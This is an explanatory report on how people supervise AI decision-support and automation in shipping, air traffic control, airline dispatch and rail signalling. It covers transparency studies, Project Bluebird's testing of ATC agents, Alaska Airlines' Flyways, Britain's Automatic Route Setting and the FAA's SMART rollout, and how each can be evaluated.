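### Showing ship's officers what the system intends

Ship's officers may come to depend on transparency more than controllers do, because some ships now being planned would avoid collisions by themselves while an officer supervises, possibly from shore. This goes beyond decision support, since the ship turns unless the officer intervenes, but the officer has a similar judgement to make about whether the planned manoeuvre is safe, and has to make it in time.

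Koen van de Merwe and colleagues worked out what such an officer needs to see by observing and interviewing 11 navigators and developing displays with five. A presentation by DNV (2023), a company that sets technical standards for ships, divides the information into four parts that resemble the four functions of automation. The display can show which objects the system has detected, which of them it treats as a risk, what manoeuvre it plans and how it is carrying out that manoeuvre.

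Each part could help an officer notice a different error. If a fishing boat is visible through the window but missing from the list of detected objects, the officer knows the system will not avoid it. If the boat is on the list but not marked as a risk, the sensors are working and the fault is in the analysis. An officer who sees only the planned turn has to infer all this from the ship's behaviour, and by then there may be little room to manoeuvre.

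*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested transparency with 34 navigators, who had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. It concludes that transparency is an important requirement for safe supervision.

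The unchanged workload is encouraging, because the extra information could have overloaded the officers. But a task can take longer without feeling harder, and the additional time leaves less time to override. In the experiment with Swedish trainee controllers, the median response time to advice in a colleague's style was 10.2 seconds with a simpler diagram and 13.3 seconds with one that showed all possible speeds. The difference in response times was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, trainees may have been checking more carefully or may have found the diagram harder to read.

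Faster decisions are equally ambiguous, because an officer who decides quickly may have understood the display at once or may have stopped checking it. To tell these apart, an experiment has to include wrong manoeuvres and count how many the officers stop. Interpreting the display correctly is only the first part of stopping a wrong manoeuvre.

Other research suggests that the effects of transparency vary. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 articles and found promising effects on performance, without added workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes a simulator test with nautical students and licensed navigators, in which labels, diagrams and simulations did not consistently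 improve awareness. Participants also tended to make passive decisions.

The type of automation may explain part of the difference. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on operating an industrial plant. Transparency helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but no benefit appeared when it carried out whole procedures. A display can easily show that a valve is closing, but it is harder to show why a program has chosen one sequence of actions over another. The second is closer to what an officer must judge when a ship's automation plans several turns through traffic.

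### Help with the decision instead of a finished answer

When software explains a recommendation it has already made, the person starts with the answer and works backwards, looking for reasons why it might be wrong. In their study of pilots choosing a diversion airport, Zhang and colleagues also tested continuous support that lets pilots work forwards. It helped pilots follow and compare the relevant information about the airports, so that they could understand their options before choosing one.

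Each of the 32 pilots used one of four versions of the tool: the plain table of airports, the table with recommendations, the table with continuous support, or the table with both. Zhang and colleagues concluded that continuous support could help pilots think beyond the limits of the system. This could help pilots correct the system in cases like the Hanover diversion, where most pilots who saw only recommendations overlooked the traffic missing from the software's data.

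Continuous support also sped up decisions when the researchers combined it with recommendations, plausibly because a pilot who already knows the state of the nearby airports needs less time to judge a proposal. The result suggests that designers can give a recommendation and still support the rest of the decision. But the benefit was easy to disrupt, and with only eight pilots in each group, two or three unusual pilots could change the result.

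The pilots also had more time than most controllers. A pilot naturally builds up a picture over an hour of cruising flight and may never need it, but a controller with 15 aircraft on the display can't study the alternatives for each one in advance.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, called evaluative AI. The person suggests possible answers, and the software gives evidence for and against each one but doesn't recommend any by default. Miller argued that this fits how people make difficult decisions, because they normally form a few hypotheses and test them instead of judging one finished answer.

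The earlier example of two converging aircraft shows how this could work. Suppose the controller considers turning B ten degrees right. The software would show that this narrows the predicted gap from 2.8 miles to 2.4. If the controller then tries ten degrees left, the software would list the 8.0-mile gap as a reason for the turn and the remaining 12% chance of a breach as a reason against it. It could also show that turning A instead would give the same gap. The controller learns how the options compare and, if something goes wrong later, has already thought about the traffic.

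When software recommends an action, the person has to catch its errors. Under Miller's proposal, the software also helps catch the person's errors, such as the right turn that would have made the conflict worse. The person keeps practising the decision, which partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost skill.

The proposal has its own weaknesses. A controller who never thinks of turning A will not get evidence about it unless the software is allowed to add options. Comparing three options at ten seconds each takes half a minute, which could use up the time available for the turn. A wrong wind forecast would distort the evidence about every option, as with Mallard's simulations.

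Electricity operators have gone further with this idea than transport operators. The GridOptions tool uses evaluative AI, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI decision-support tool deployed in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. They give no figures for how it affects operators' reliance. Network operators often have longer to compare options than air traffic controllers do, so the closest match in transport is probably a traffic manager's planning tool.

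A display can also show the limits of what is possible and leave the solution to the person, as the diagram in the MAHALO study did. According to Zou and colleagues, the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced such a tool in 2024 to help controllers resolve conflicts. They say these displays support controllers well but often don't lead to the most efficient solution. That may be acceptable if controllers can see the options they are choosing between.

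### Testing AI as trainee controllers

The designs described so far change how the software communicates with the person. Another approach requires the software to control traffic by the methods that controllers learn at college. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test for this, called Machine Basic Training, which Project Bluebird built.

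New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in an imaginary sector called Medway. Project Bluebird recreated the exercises in its own simulator, where AI agents (programs that choose and issue instructions themselves) can practise on them any number of times. The researchers keep the final exercises hidden, as the college does with its trainees, so that developers can't tune an agent to the answers.

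In the final test, an agent controls traffic in three 30-minute simulations. College instructors watch and write a report on each run, grading every area of competence on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides, without a fixed pass mark, whether each area is satisfactory. Small, isolated errors are unlikely to fail an agent, but a pattern of errors may. The test leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as attitude to training, so an agent that passed would not have completed everything a trainee must.

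The researchers also checked whether the instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and others by agents. Spearman's correlation between two instructors' rankings of the runs averaged 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

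The W of 0.64 and the average correlation of 0.59 largely express the same result. When m instructors all rank the same runs, the average correlation is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). For seven instructors, this is (7 × 0.64 − 1)/6 = 0.58, very close to the reported 0.59. The agreement was far above chance and about as good for agents as for trainees. Instructors could still differ enough that a borderline agent might do well with one and badly with another. The written reports and the separate assessor help guard against that.

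Project Bluebird tested two agents. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with controllers. Falcon plans a route and heights for each aircraft, then repeatedly adjusts the plans to find safer and more efficient ones. The assessor graded them as follows.

| Area of competence | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
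|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk's improvement shows how useful written comments can be. After the first test, the assessor noted that some aircraft had left the sector at the wrong height and that Hawk's plans didn't always take the wider traffic into account. The developers then made Hawk give more priority to exit heights, find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In the second test, in August, every aircraft left at the agreed height. If that test used the same three exercises, though, they were no longer entirely hidden from the developers, who had read detailed comments on the first runs.

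### Keeping aircraft apart is not enough

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor's comments record no loss of separation for either. Carvell and colleagues explain that the course requires controllers to ensure separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart without further action.

Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the altitude of another that is about to cross its path. An agent could let the first aircraft climb all the way and plan to turn it in two minutes. That works as long as the agent gives the second instruction on time and the pilot responds. A trained controller might first have the aircraft stop its climb 1,000 feet below the other, then clear it higher once they have passed. If the radio fails after the first instruction, the aircraft are still safely apart.

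This technique could help human supervisors more than any on-screen explanation. A supervisor can take several minutes to notice that the rest of a plan is poor if the recommended instruction is safe by itself, but has only two minutes to spot the problem and act if the instruction's safety depends on a turn two minutes later.

Both agents would have passed a test that only counted losses of separation. The instructors noticed the weakness because they also judged the agents' methods. They recorded one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six cases in which it failed to ensure separation. Developers could check this standard automatically by simulating each recommended instruction with no follow-up, as Mallard already does to check what would happen if aircraft lost radio contact.

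### Is taught technique easier to anticipate?

Carvell and colleagues found that Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling in the individual runs, because its rules came partly from experts and produced techniques that instructors recognised. Falcon was more likely to search for highly optimised paths than to work in an orderly, repeatable way. A controller would plausibly find Hawk easier to predict.

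The test doesn't prove it, though, because the instructors graded what the agents had done and did not have to predict what the agents would do next. The researchers could easily test this directly by pausing a run when a conflict appears, asking the instructor to write down the next instruction they expect from the agent, and comparing the answers for Hawk, Falcon and a human trainee.

The research on conformance gives reasons for doubt. Controllers trained in the same system still disagree about whether to pass in front of another aircraft or behind it. In MAHALO, advice based on the average controller did well in one Swedish scenario and badly in the other. But unlike an average, a taught technique follows a rule that controllers may still know even if they wouldn't choose it themselves. For example, someone who prefers to pass in front can learn to predict a colleague who always passes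 behind.

The feedback that Kent and colleagues want to collect on Mallard could help map these differences, because controllers would all be judging its solutions to the same training exercises. Comparing the remedies they prefer would show where controllers from different regions or types of sector disagree, and so where no single technique will seem natural to everyone.

As with other rule-based advice, a controller might accept Hawk's familiar turns without checking the surrounding traffic. The course standard partly protects against this, because an instruction that ensures separation must work with all the traffic nearby. Neither agent had reached that standard by August 2025.

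### Better correction or only more acceptance

Most of these studies measured whether people liked the advice, accepted it or understood it. Far fewer can say whether people corrected more errors.

| Design | Effect on acceptance or understanding | Evidence on correcting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in the person's own style | Acceptance rose from 57% to 75% in Ireland; later results were weak or mixed | None; the replayed advice was workable |
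| More transparent display for controllers | No overall effect, and sometimes less agreement | Indirect; some controllers changed advice that didn't match their preference |
| More transparent display for ship's officers | Affected awareness and task performance, but not workload | Indirect; the officers interpreted what the system showed |
| Continuous support for pilots | Faster decisions when combined with recommendations | Some; pilots thought more about matters outside the software's data |
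| Evidence for and against options | Not measured in transport | None in transport |
| Training to college standards | Instructors recognised Hawk's techniques | None; the agents worked without a supervisor |

Continuous support has the strongest evidence that it helps people correct errors, because Zhang and colleagues used a scenario in which the recommendation had a real weakness. Transparency comes second. It tended to reduce agreement in MAHALO, which is more encouraging than a general rise in acceptance because it suggests that people were comparing the advice with something. Conformance has the clearest numbers, but they show only that people reject good advice less often.

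Machine Basic Training can reduce a different term in the joint error formula, w, which is the share of recommendations that are wrong. Instructions that ensure separation also give a supervisor more time. The test doesn't measure d, r or h, because no one was supervising the agents, so a college pass would be good evidence about the agent but wouldn't show how well the agent and a controller perform as a team.

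The missing experiment would give controllers advice in either their own style or a different one, make a few of the recommendations unsafe, and count how many of those the controllers catch. If advice in their own style lowered the catch rate from 60% to 40%, researchers would need about 97 unsafe recommendations for each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each controller saw only one unsafe recommendation, to keep errors rare, the experiment would need about 194 controllers. The replay studies and MAHALO together had 64 participants, including trainees.

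## Tools in daily use in airlines, railways and national airspace

Professionals at airlines and railways already use AI decision-support tools every day, whereas few research teams could recruit 194 controllers for one experiment. Records from daily use cover real traffic, experienced staff and habits formed over years, but they usually lack a control group of similar staff handling similar traffic without the tool.

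Observation without a control group can still show how people use a tool. A researcher can watch signallers stop an automatic system from setting a route and ask them why. But the researcher can't tell how much delay the tool prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

### An airline's route adviser

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines used to pick most routes from a short list. *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (Kahn, 2021) gives the example of Seattle to Boston, where they might choose Route 1 in a strong westerly wind and Route 3 in a southerly wind. They looked up weather, winds and closed airspace in about a dozen separate databases, but had no practical way to account for every other flight planned that day.

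Flyways, software from the American company Air Space Intelligence, predicts the weather and the positions of other aircraft. When it finds a route that would use less fuel than the ready-made one, it suggests the change and the dispatcher decides whether to accept it. Pasha Saleh, who led the project at Alaska Airlines, told Popular Science (*Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*) that a person would need 30 to 40 minutes to find such a route. Kwon reports in the magazine Aerospace America that a dispatcher typically has about 20 flights to plan, so redoing every route by hand would take at least ten hours. The dispatcher can still check whether a suggested route crosses a storm or closed airspace.

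Alaska Airlines tried Flyways for six months, starting in mid-2020. According to World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021), Flyways identified possible savings in distance and fuel on 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If each of those flights received one recommendation, about 20% of all mainline flights (0.64 × 0.32) changed route because of Flyways.

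Saleh gave Kahn two reasons for the refusals. Flyways sometimes recommends a route straight towards a storm because it predicts that the storm will have cleared by the time the flight arrives, and a dispatcher may prefer not to rely on that prediction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States and runs its air traffic control, also prefers airlines to use certain routes. Dispatchers know that it may turn down an alternative even if it is more efficient.

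A dispatcher may reject a route because they doubt the software's storm forecast, or because they expect the FAA to refuse it, even if they agree with everything the software predicted. Both count as rejections in the acceptance rate. The announcement describes only the recommendations that were "evaluated and accepted", so it is also unclear how many of the others dispatchers examined and how many they ignored.

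### What a 32% acceptance rate can mean

Suppose software recommends 1,000 routes and dispatchers accept 320. The table shows three invented airlines that would all report this 32% acceptance rate. A decision is right if the dispatcher accepts a route worth flying or rejects one that isn't.

| Airline | Routes worth flying | Accepted | Routes not worth flying | Accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
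| Dispatchers judge well | 340 | 310 | 660 | 10 | 960 |
| Dispatchers distrust the tool | 900 | 300 | 100 | 20 | 380 |
| Dispatchers choose at random | 600 | 192 | 400 | 128 | 464 |

Managers can't tell from the acceptance rate alone why dispatchers reject most of the software's advice. If the software is poor, the dispatchers are protecting the airline from it, and the airline should improve the software. If the software is good, the dispatchers are wasting most of its advice, and the airline should find out why they don't believe it.

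Even a record of how each route would have turned out needs careful reading, because a dispatcher can be right to refuse a route that would have worked. Suppose a route saves 5 minutes if a storm clears and costs 90 minutes if it doesn't and the flight has to divert. A dispatcher who thinks the storm is 90% likely to clear should expect to lose time by accepting:

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 90 = −4.5 minutes

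The route is the better choice on average only if the chance of clearing is above 90/95, or about 95%. If the chance is 90% and the dispatcher refuses every such route, nine out of ten refusals will look overcautious afterwards, even though refusing was the better policy.

Alaska Airlines expected its dispatchers to accept more recommendations as they got used to the software. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, said they were sceptical at first but changed their minds fairly quickly once they saw results (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*). A rising acceptance rate would fit that account, but the rate would also rise if the software stopped suggesting routes that the FAA tends to refuse, or if busy dispatchers stopped checking its recommendations.

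### Asking why a dispatcher said no

When a dispatcher dismisses a recommendation, Flyways prompts for a reason, such as the weather or a route too close to an area the aircraft should avoid. These reasons give the airline far more information than the anonymous thumbs down in DB InfraGO's railway pilot would. If most refusals in a month concern storms, the developers know which forecast to examine and can check whether each storm had cleared by the time the flight would have reached it.

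Refusals based on the FAA's preferences are harder to check, because nobody learns whether the FAA would have approved a route the dispatcher did not submit. The dispatchers' beliefs about those preferences could be years out of date, and the airline could not tell from its records unless it submitted some of these routes.

The answers also help train the software. Kwon reports that the developers filter out some of this data so that Flyways doesn't merely imitate dispatchers. Without a filter, the software could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting what dispatchers would have chosen anyway, and the airline would gain nothing from it. But someone has to decide which refusals the software should learn from. If the developers discard storm refusals as excess caution, they may lose the best evidence that the storm forecast is unreliable.

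Neither Kwon nor Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool* mentions a similar prompt for recommendations that dispatchers accept. Automation bias would show up among these acceptances, since a dispatcher who follows bad advice without checking it doesn't have to give a reason. An airline could also ask for a reason after a small random sample of acceptances. An answer such as "The wind is better further north" suggests that the dispatcher looked at the route, while a blank answer suggests that they didn't.

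### How much fuel the tool saves

Alaska Airlines credits the six-month trial with saving 480,000 gallons of fuel. The airline's *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways* adds that the pandemic had sharply reduced flying at the time. In a later account, the airline reports that Flyways finds possible improvements for 55% of flights and saved over 1.2 million gallons in one year. Rose, writing in August 2026, gives the airline's figure as roughly a million gallons a year.

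These amounts are small compared with the airline's total consumption, which Kahn puts at 750 million gallons a year before the pandemic. On that figure, 1.2 million gallons would be about 0.16% of the total. Jayant Mukhopadhaya of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, told Kwon that the savings were about what one would expect but "not a huge reduction in fuel burn".

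The time savings are harder to compare. Kahn reports 5.3 minutes per flight during the trial, and Kwon reports 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022. These averages may cover different flights, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the tool became worse. Popular Science describes the 5.3 minutes as the difference between the software's routes and those made by people. If 20% of flights used a route that was 5.3 minutes faster, the average saving over all flights would be 1.1 minutes.

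A more basic difficulty is that each flight takes only one route, so the airline has to estimate how much fuel the other route would have used. Choosing the route with the largest predicted saving also tends to favour overly optimistic predictions. Alaska could measure the saving more reliably by picking a route at random when a dispatcher considers both safe and acceptable, then comparing the fuel that the two groups of flights actually burn.

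### British signallers and a system that acts by itself

British railways have used Automatic Route Setting (ARS) in their modern signalling centres since the late 1980s. It compares approaching trains with the timetable, sets a route for each, and decides which goes first when late trains get in each other's way. ARS goes beyond decision support because it carries out its choices unless the signaller intervenes. The signaller still has to anticipate those choices and correct bad ones, so experience with ARS is useful evidence about supervision.

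For *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, Balfe (2010) interviewed eight signallers and two former signallers with long experience, and analysed older video recordings of signallers at work. One signaller called the job "reverse thinking", because with Automatic Route Setting (ARS) the signaller has to act quickly to stop a train, whereas in older signal boxes a train stopped if the signaller did nothing.

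Most interviewees liked the system, and one estimated that it did what it should 85 to 95% of the time. It handled punctual trains well, but signallers often couldn't predict what it would do with late ones, even after many years. Balfe found several reasons for this.

ARS doesn't show in advance which route it will set for a train, or when. The colour of a train's number on the screen indicates only whether ARS is controlling that train. Signallers can type a query about a train, but "it won't necessarily tell you the truth," one signaller said. ARS recalculates every ten seconds, so the answer may no longer hold when it sets the route.

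The rules for resolving conflicts are also hard to learn. Programmers have to set weights separately for every workstation, and signallers knew only vaguely which factors ARS considers. The nine-week course for new signallers didn't cover ARS, so they picked up what they could from colleagues in the signal box, who might not fully understand it either.

Some of ARS's choices also followed outdated priorities. Programmers wrote its rules before the railway introduced a performance measure that penalises trains arriving five or more minutes late. Suppose one train is 4 minutes late and another is 12 minutes late, and whichever waits at a junction loses 2 more minutes. A signaller trying to meet the target would send the first train ahead, since the second has already missed it. One signaller said ARS gives a train more priority the later it gets, so it may send the second train ahead instead.

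Missing information caused other surprises. ARS can keep giving priority to a train that has broken down, leaving the trains behind it waiting. A single missing code in the timetable data is enough to stop ARS from recognising a train. The planners who enter those codes work elsewhere and had no formal way of hearing about problems caused by missing codes.

Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* reports that ARS sometimes set routes at London's Paddington station so ingenious that they could disconcert even an experienced driver.

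### How signallers hold the automation back

Signallers developed several ways to work around ARS. The most common uses reminders, which are safety devices. A reminder was once a cap that signallers placed over a lever so that they wouldn't pull it by mistake, for example while engineers were on the track. The computer version also prevents ARS from setting the route, so signallers place reminders wherever they think ARS might send the wrong train first, then remove them when the right train has passed.

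Signallers can also set a route themselves before ARS does, take one train out of its control, or switch it off for part of the area. Each method makes the next few minutes predictable but gives the signaller something else to remember. If the signaller forgets about a train outside ARS's control, which is most likely during a disruption, the train stops at the next red signal.

These workarounds depend on noticing the problem early. Signallers told Balfe that they watch the approaches to busy junctions closely and pay much less attention to plain stretches of line, where ARS has no choice to make. One said, "You know what it might not do." They know roughly where ARS tends to go wrong, even if they can't say what it will do.

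*Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011) concludes from interviews that signallers had found largely successful ways to cope with the automation despite their limited ability to predict it. Interviews can't show how often the coping failed, because signallers may have forgotten, or never noticed, delays they could have prevented. Because of the interlocking, a bad choice by ARS normally causes only delay, so signallers can learn by trial and error. Air traffic controllers have no equivalent protection against a bad turn instruction.

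### Ninety minutes at a workstation

To see how much signallers intervene, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 of them at four signalling centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, all between 4.30 and 6 p.m., and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16% | 73% |
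| Quiet time, with no signalling work | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Communicating | 8% | under 1% | 21% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |

Nine per cent of 90 minutes is about eight minutes, and a typical intervention took eight seconds or less, so the average signaller stepped in roughly 60 times, or once every minute and a half. Supervision in these centres was therefore fairly active, unlike the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge worried about, even though most observations took place on days when trains were running smoothly. No signaller left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

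Signallers at the same workstation, with nearly the same trains, intervened to very different degrees. Balfe and colleagues found that those who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to report that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, that they could rely on it, and that they trusted it. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how competent they thought it was.

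The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real control rooms. That is plausible, but all the signallers used the same kind of system and broadly agreed that it did well on normal days and badly during disruption. A factor on which people agree can't explain why they behave differently, even if it strongly affects all of them.

The comparison was also small, with eight signallers in the low group and five in the high group. If the researchers tested all 19 questionnaire statements against three kinds of activity, they made 57 comparisons, and about three would be significant by chance. They found nine significant results, so the overall pattern is probably real, but any single result could be due to chance.

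The study can't determine the direction of influence. Understanding ARS may reduce the need to intervene, but signallers who often intervene may also see more of its odd decisions and so feel that they understand it less. The questionnaire recorded how well signallers thought they understood ARS but did not test their knowledge. A better test would be to pause a replay and ask each signaller what ARS will do next.

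A low number of interventions does not show good supervision either. ARS treats inaction as acceptance, so a signaller who rightly leaves it alone looks the same in the data as one who has missed a mistake. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that their method records what people do but not why. To judge the interventions, they would also have needed to know how much delay each one prevented or caused.

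An experiment reported in *Impact of automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, can supply part of that comparison. It measured signallers' performance and workload at three levels of automation, from signallers controlling every train themselves to software setting routes from the timetable. Balfe's thesis reports that ARS reduced workload and improved performance even though it gave signallers so little information. An operator can therefore benefit from a tool that its staff find hard to predict, though a more predictable one might help more.

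### Automation that carries out a person's plan

One signaller in Balfe's study could easily predict what ARS would do, because the railway had never paid to program the conflict rules in that centre and ARS only followed the timetable. The signaller recalled one recent occasion when ARS sent a train in an unexpected direction, but ARS was right because the timetable had changed. The simplest version in the study was also the easiest to supervise, though this is one person's account of one centre.

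Balfe summarises work by the Swedish researchers Kauppi, Sandblad and others, who found that automated tools in Swedish rail control were too complex to predict and sometimes acted against the signaller's plan. During disruptions, signallers avoided surprises by blocking the automation and working by hand. The researchers called this "control by exception" and proposed "control by awareness" instead, in which signallers can see how traffic is developing and prevent problems.

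Automated route-setting requires a plan that people can easily change, because a timetable soon becomes obsolete when trains run late. The signaller keeps the plan up to date, and the automation only carries it out. Suppose a northbound train is ten minutes late on a single-track line. The signaller changes the plan so that it meets a southbound train at a different passing place, and the automation sets the routes for both trains to match. The signaller can predict those routes because they follow from the signaller's own decision.

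Balfe reports that Dutch signallers already control disrupted traffic by changing the timetable that the automation follows. Doing the same with ARS was difficult because its timetable editor was old and awkward, and one signaller said that using it was "not really anyone's job".

The approach reverses the usual arrangement in decision support, where the software proposes and a person reviews. It keeps signallers in practice and means they don't have to guess what the software will do, but it also leaves them with most of the thinking. After a major failure, a signaller may have to replan dozens of trains, and the automation will carry out any plan the signaller hasn't had time to correct. Software could help by pointing out conflicts in the new plan and suggesting changes, as long as no change took effect until the signaller adopted it.

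### SMART and the path of a recommendation

The FAA is introducing a tool like Flyways for all United States airspace. In June 2026, it gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes two connected systems. Flow Management Data and Services will replace the software that the FAA uses to balance traffic against capacity. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) will use data from that system to predict congestion and suggest changes to schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

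The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 around three airports in the Washington area. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than improve safety. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer alongside existing systems. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

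According to the aviation news site AVweb, SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and send recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic nationally. The Command Center passes them to individual air traffic control facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out.

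A hypothetical example shows what each stage could add. At 1 p.m., SMART predicts that storms will reduce arrivals in Washington at 5 p.m. and suggests sending twelve flights along a more westerly route. A specialist in Washington might know that the storm forecast has been poor all week. The Command Center can see whether the twelve flights would overload another region. A local manager in that region might know that a controller has just gone home ill, which the staffing data don't yet show.

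Three 20-minute reviews, done one after another, delay action by an hour, and some of the twelve flights may have departed by then. Three reviews also don't necessarily catch three times as many errors as one. If each reviewer catches half of all wrong recommendations and their misses are unrelated, one wrong recommendation in eight gets through. But if all three look at the same faulty weather picture and miss the same errors, half get through. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because two others are checking.

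### What 180 reroutes can show

On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its air route traffic control centres, which handle aircraft between airports. AVweb reports that, according to the FAA, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes since September, and that these flights took an average of 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel each. That is between three and four flights a day over 50 days, with a total saving of 30 hours and at most 14,400 gallons.

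The figure of 180 counts only the recommendations that people used. The acceptance rate would be 90% if SMART had recommended 200 reroutes and 9% if it had recommended 2,000. The announced results do not include the total or the number of recommendations that turned out to be wrong. Because there are three stages of review, the FAA would also need to record where each recommendation stopped. If the specialists in Washington reject most of them, the software may need work, but if local managers do, the specialists may be missing something that people in the facilities know.

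Even if none of the 180 rerouted flights had run into trouble because of the reroute, that would not rule out rare problems. If the true rate of trouble were p, the chance of seeing none in 180 reroutes would be (1 − p)¹⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.7%, so the results would still be compatible with trouble on one reroute in 60.

But the 180 flights the FAA has already rerouted could be enough to measure the time saved if it had a comparison group. Suppose flight times vary around their planned length with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 10 minutes, the FAA would need about 126 flights, half of them rerouted and half similar flights that kept their original routes.

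While only the Washington area used SMART, the FAA could also compare changes in delays there with changes in similar areas elsewhere. It gave up most of that opportunity by extending the tool to every centre at once. It could instead have added a few centres each month in random order and used those still waiting as the control group.

### The dispute over training, validation and consultation

Members of Congress objected to SMART from the start. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* quotes Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, as saying the FAA shouldn't use the people there as "guinea pigs". Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, replied that the tool is for traffic managers and doesn't automate air traffic control, and that a person makes every decision.

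Much of the criticism was about whether those people were ready to decide. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the tool until it answered questions about safety testing, training and oversight. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes their complaint that frontline workers had heard about the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all". In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART.

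Controllers don't review SMART's recommendations, but they handle the traffic that results, so training in it could still help them. A controller who knows why twelve extra flights are coming from the west can prepare for them, and can tell a local manager that the sector is already full. The experience with ARS also suggests that staff who get no formal training form their own explanations of a tool, and these may be wrong.

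On 13 October, a group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART and its parent system. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they wanted it to examine the FAA's risk assessments, its training, its consultation with staff and airlines, and its choice of crowded airspace for the first trial. In their letter, which gave no deadline, they also asked whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability.

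The FAA sharpened the dispute about validation in November when it expanded SMART on day 50 of a planned 90-day validation period, which was due to run until 20 December. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote in a letter of 24 November that they had seen no substantive evidence that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it. According to the Singapore-based news service CNA, they also asked what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed, and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

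Between the expansion and the letter, on 13 November, the FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, and AVweb reports that the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a contractor had forced through the installation of a router on a faulty fibre-optic line, which flooded the network with signals. The contractor, L3Harris, told Texas Public Radio that two types of router had been incompatible (*FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

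### The FAA's answers on 1 December

At a House hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA had expanded SMART because airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the Washington area, according to MeriTalk. He repeated that the tool runs separately from the systems controllers use, and said a safety officer was working within the project.

He also said the FAA was validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. Unlike in the chain through the Command Center, the first person to review a recommendation would be an airline dispatcher. A dispatcher and a local traffic manager have different information and different reasons to refuse, so a single acceptance rate for both would be even harder to interpret than Alaska's.

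Hank Johnson, a Democrat from Georgia, asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand, and Bedford named none. *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that Johnson did not object to modernisation itself, but told the hearing that "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress". Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, said that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, their unions should be confirming it, but they were telling him the opposite.

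SMART is separate from controllers' systems, so a fault in it can't directly change an instruction to a pilot. That safeguard doesn't answer Johnson's question, because the tool could still give poor planning advice. The lawmakers have pointed to missing evidence but haven't shown that SMART has made a harmful recommendation.

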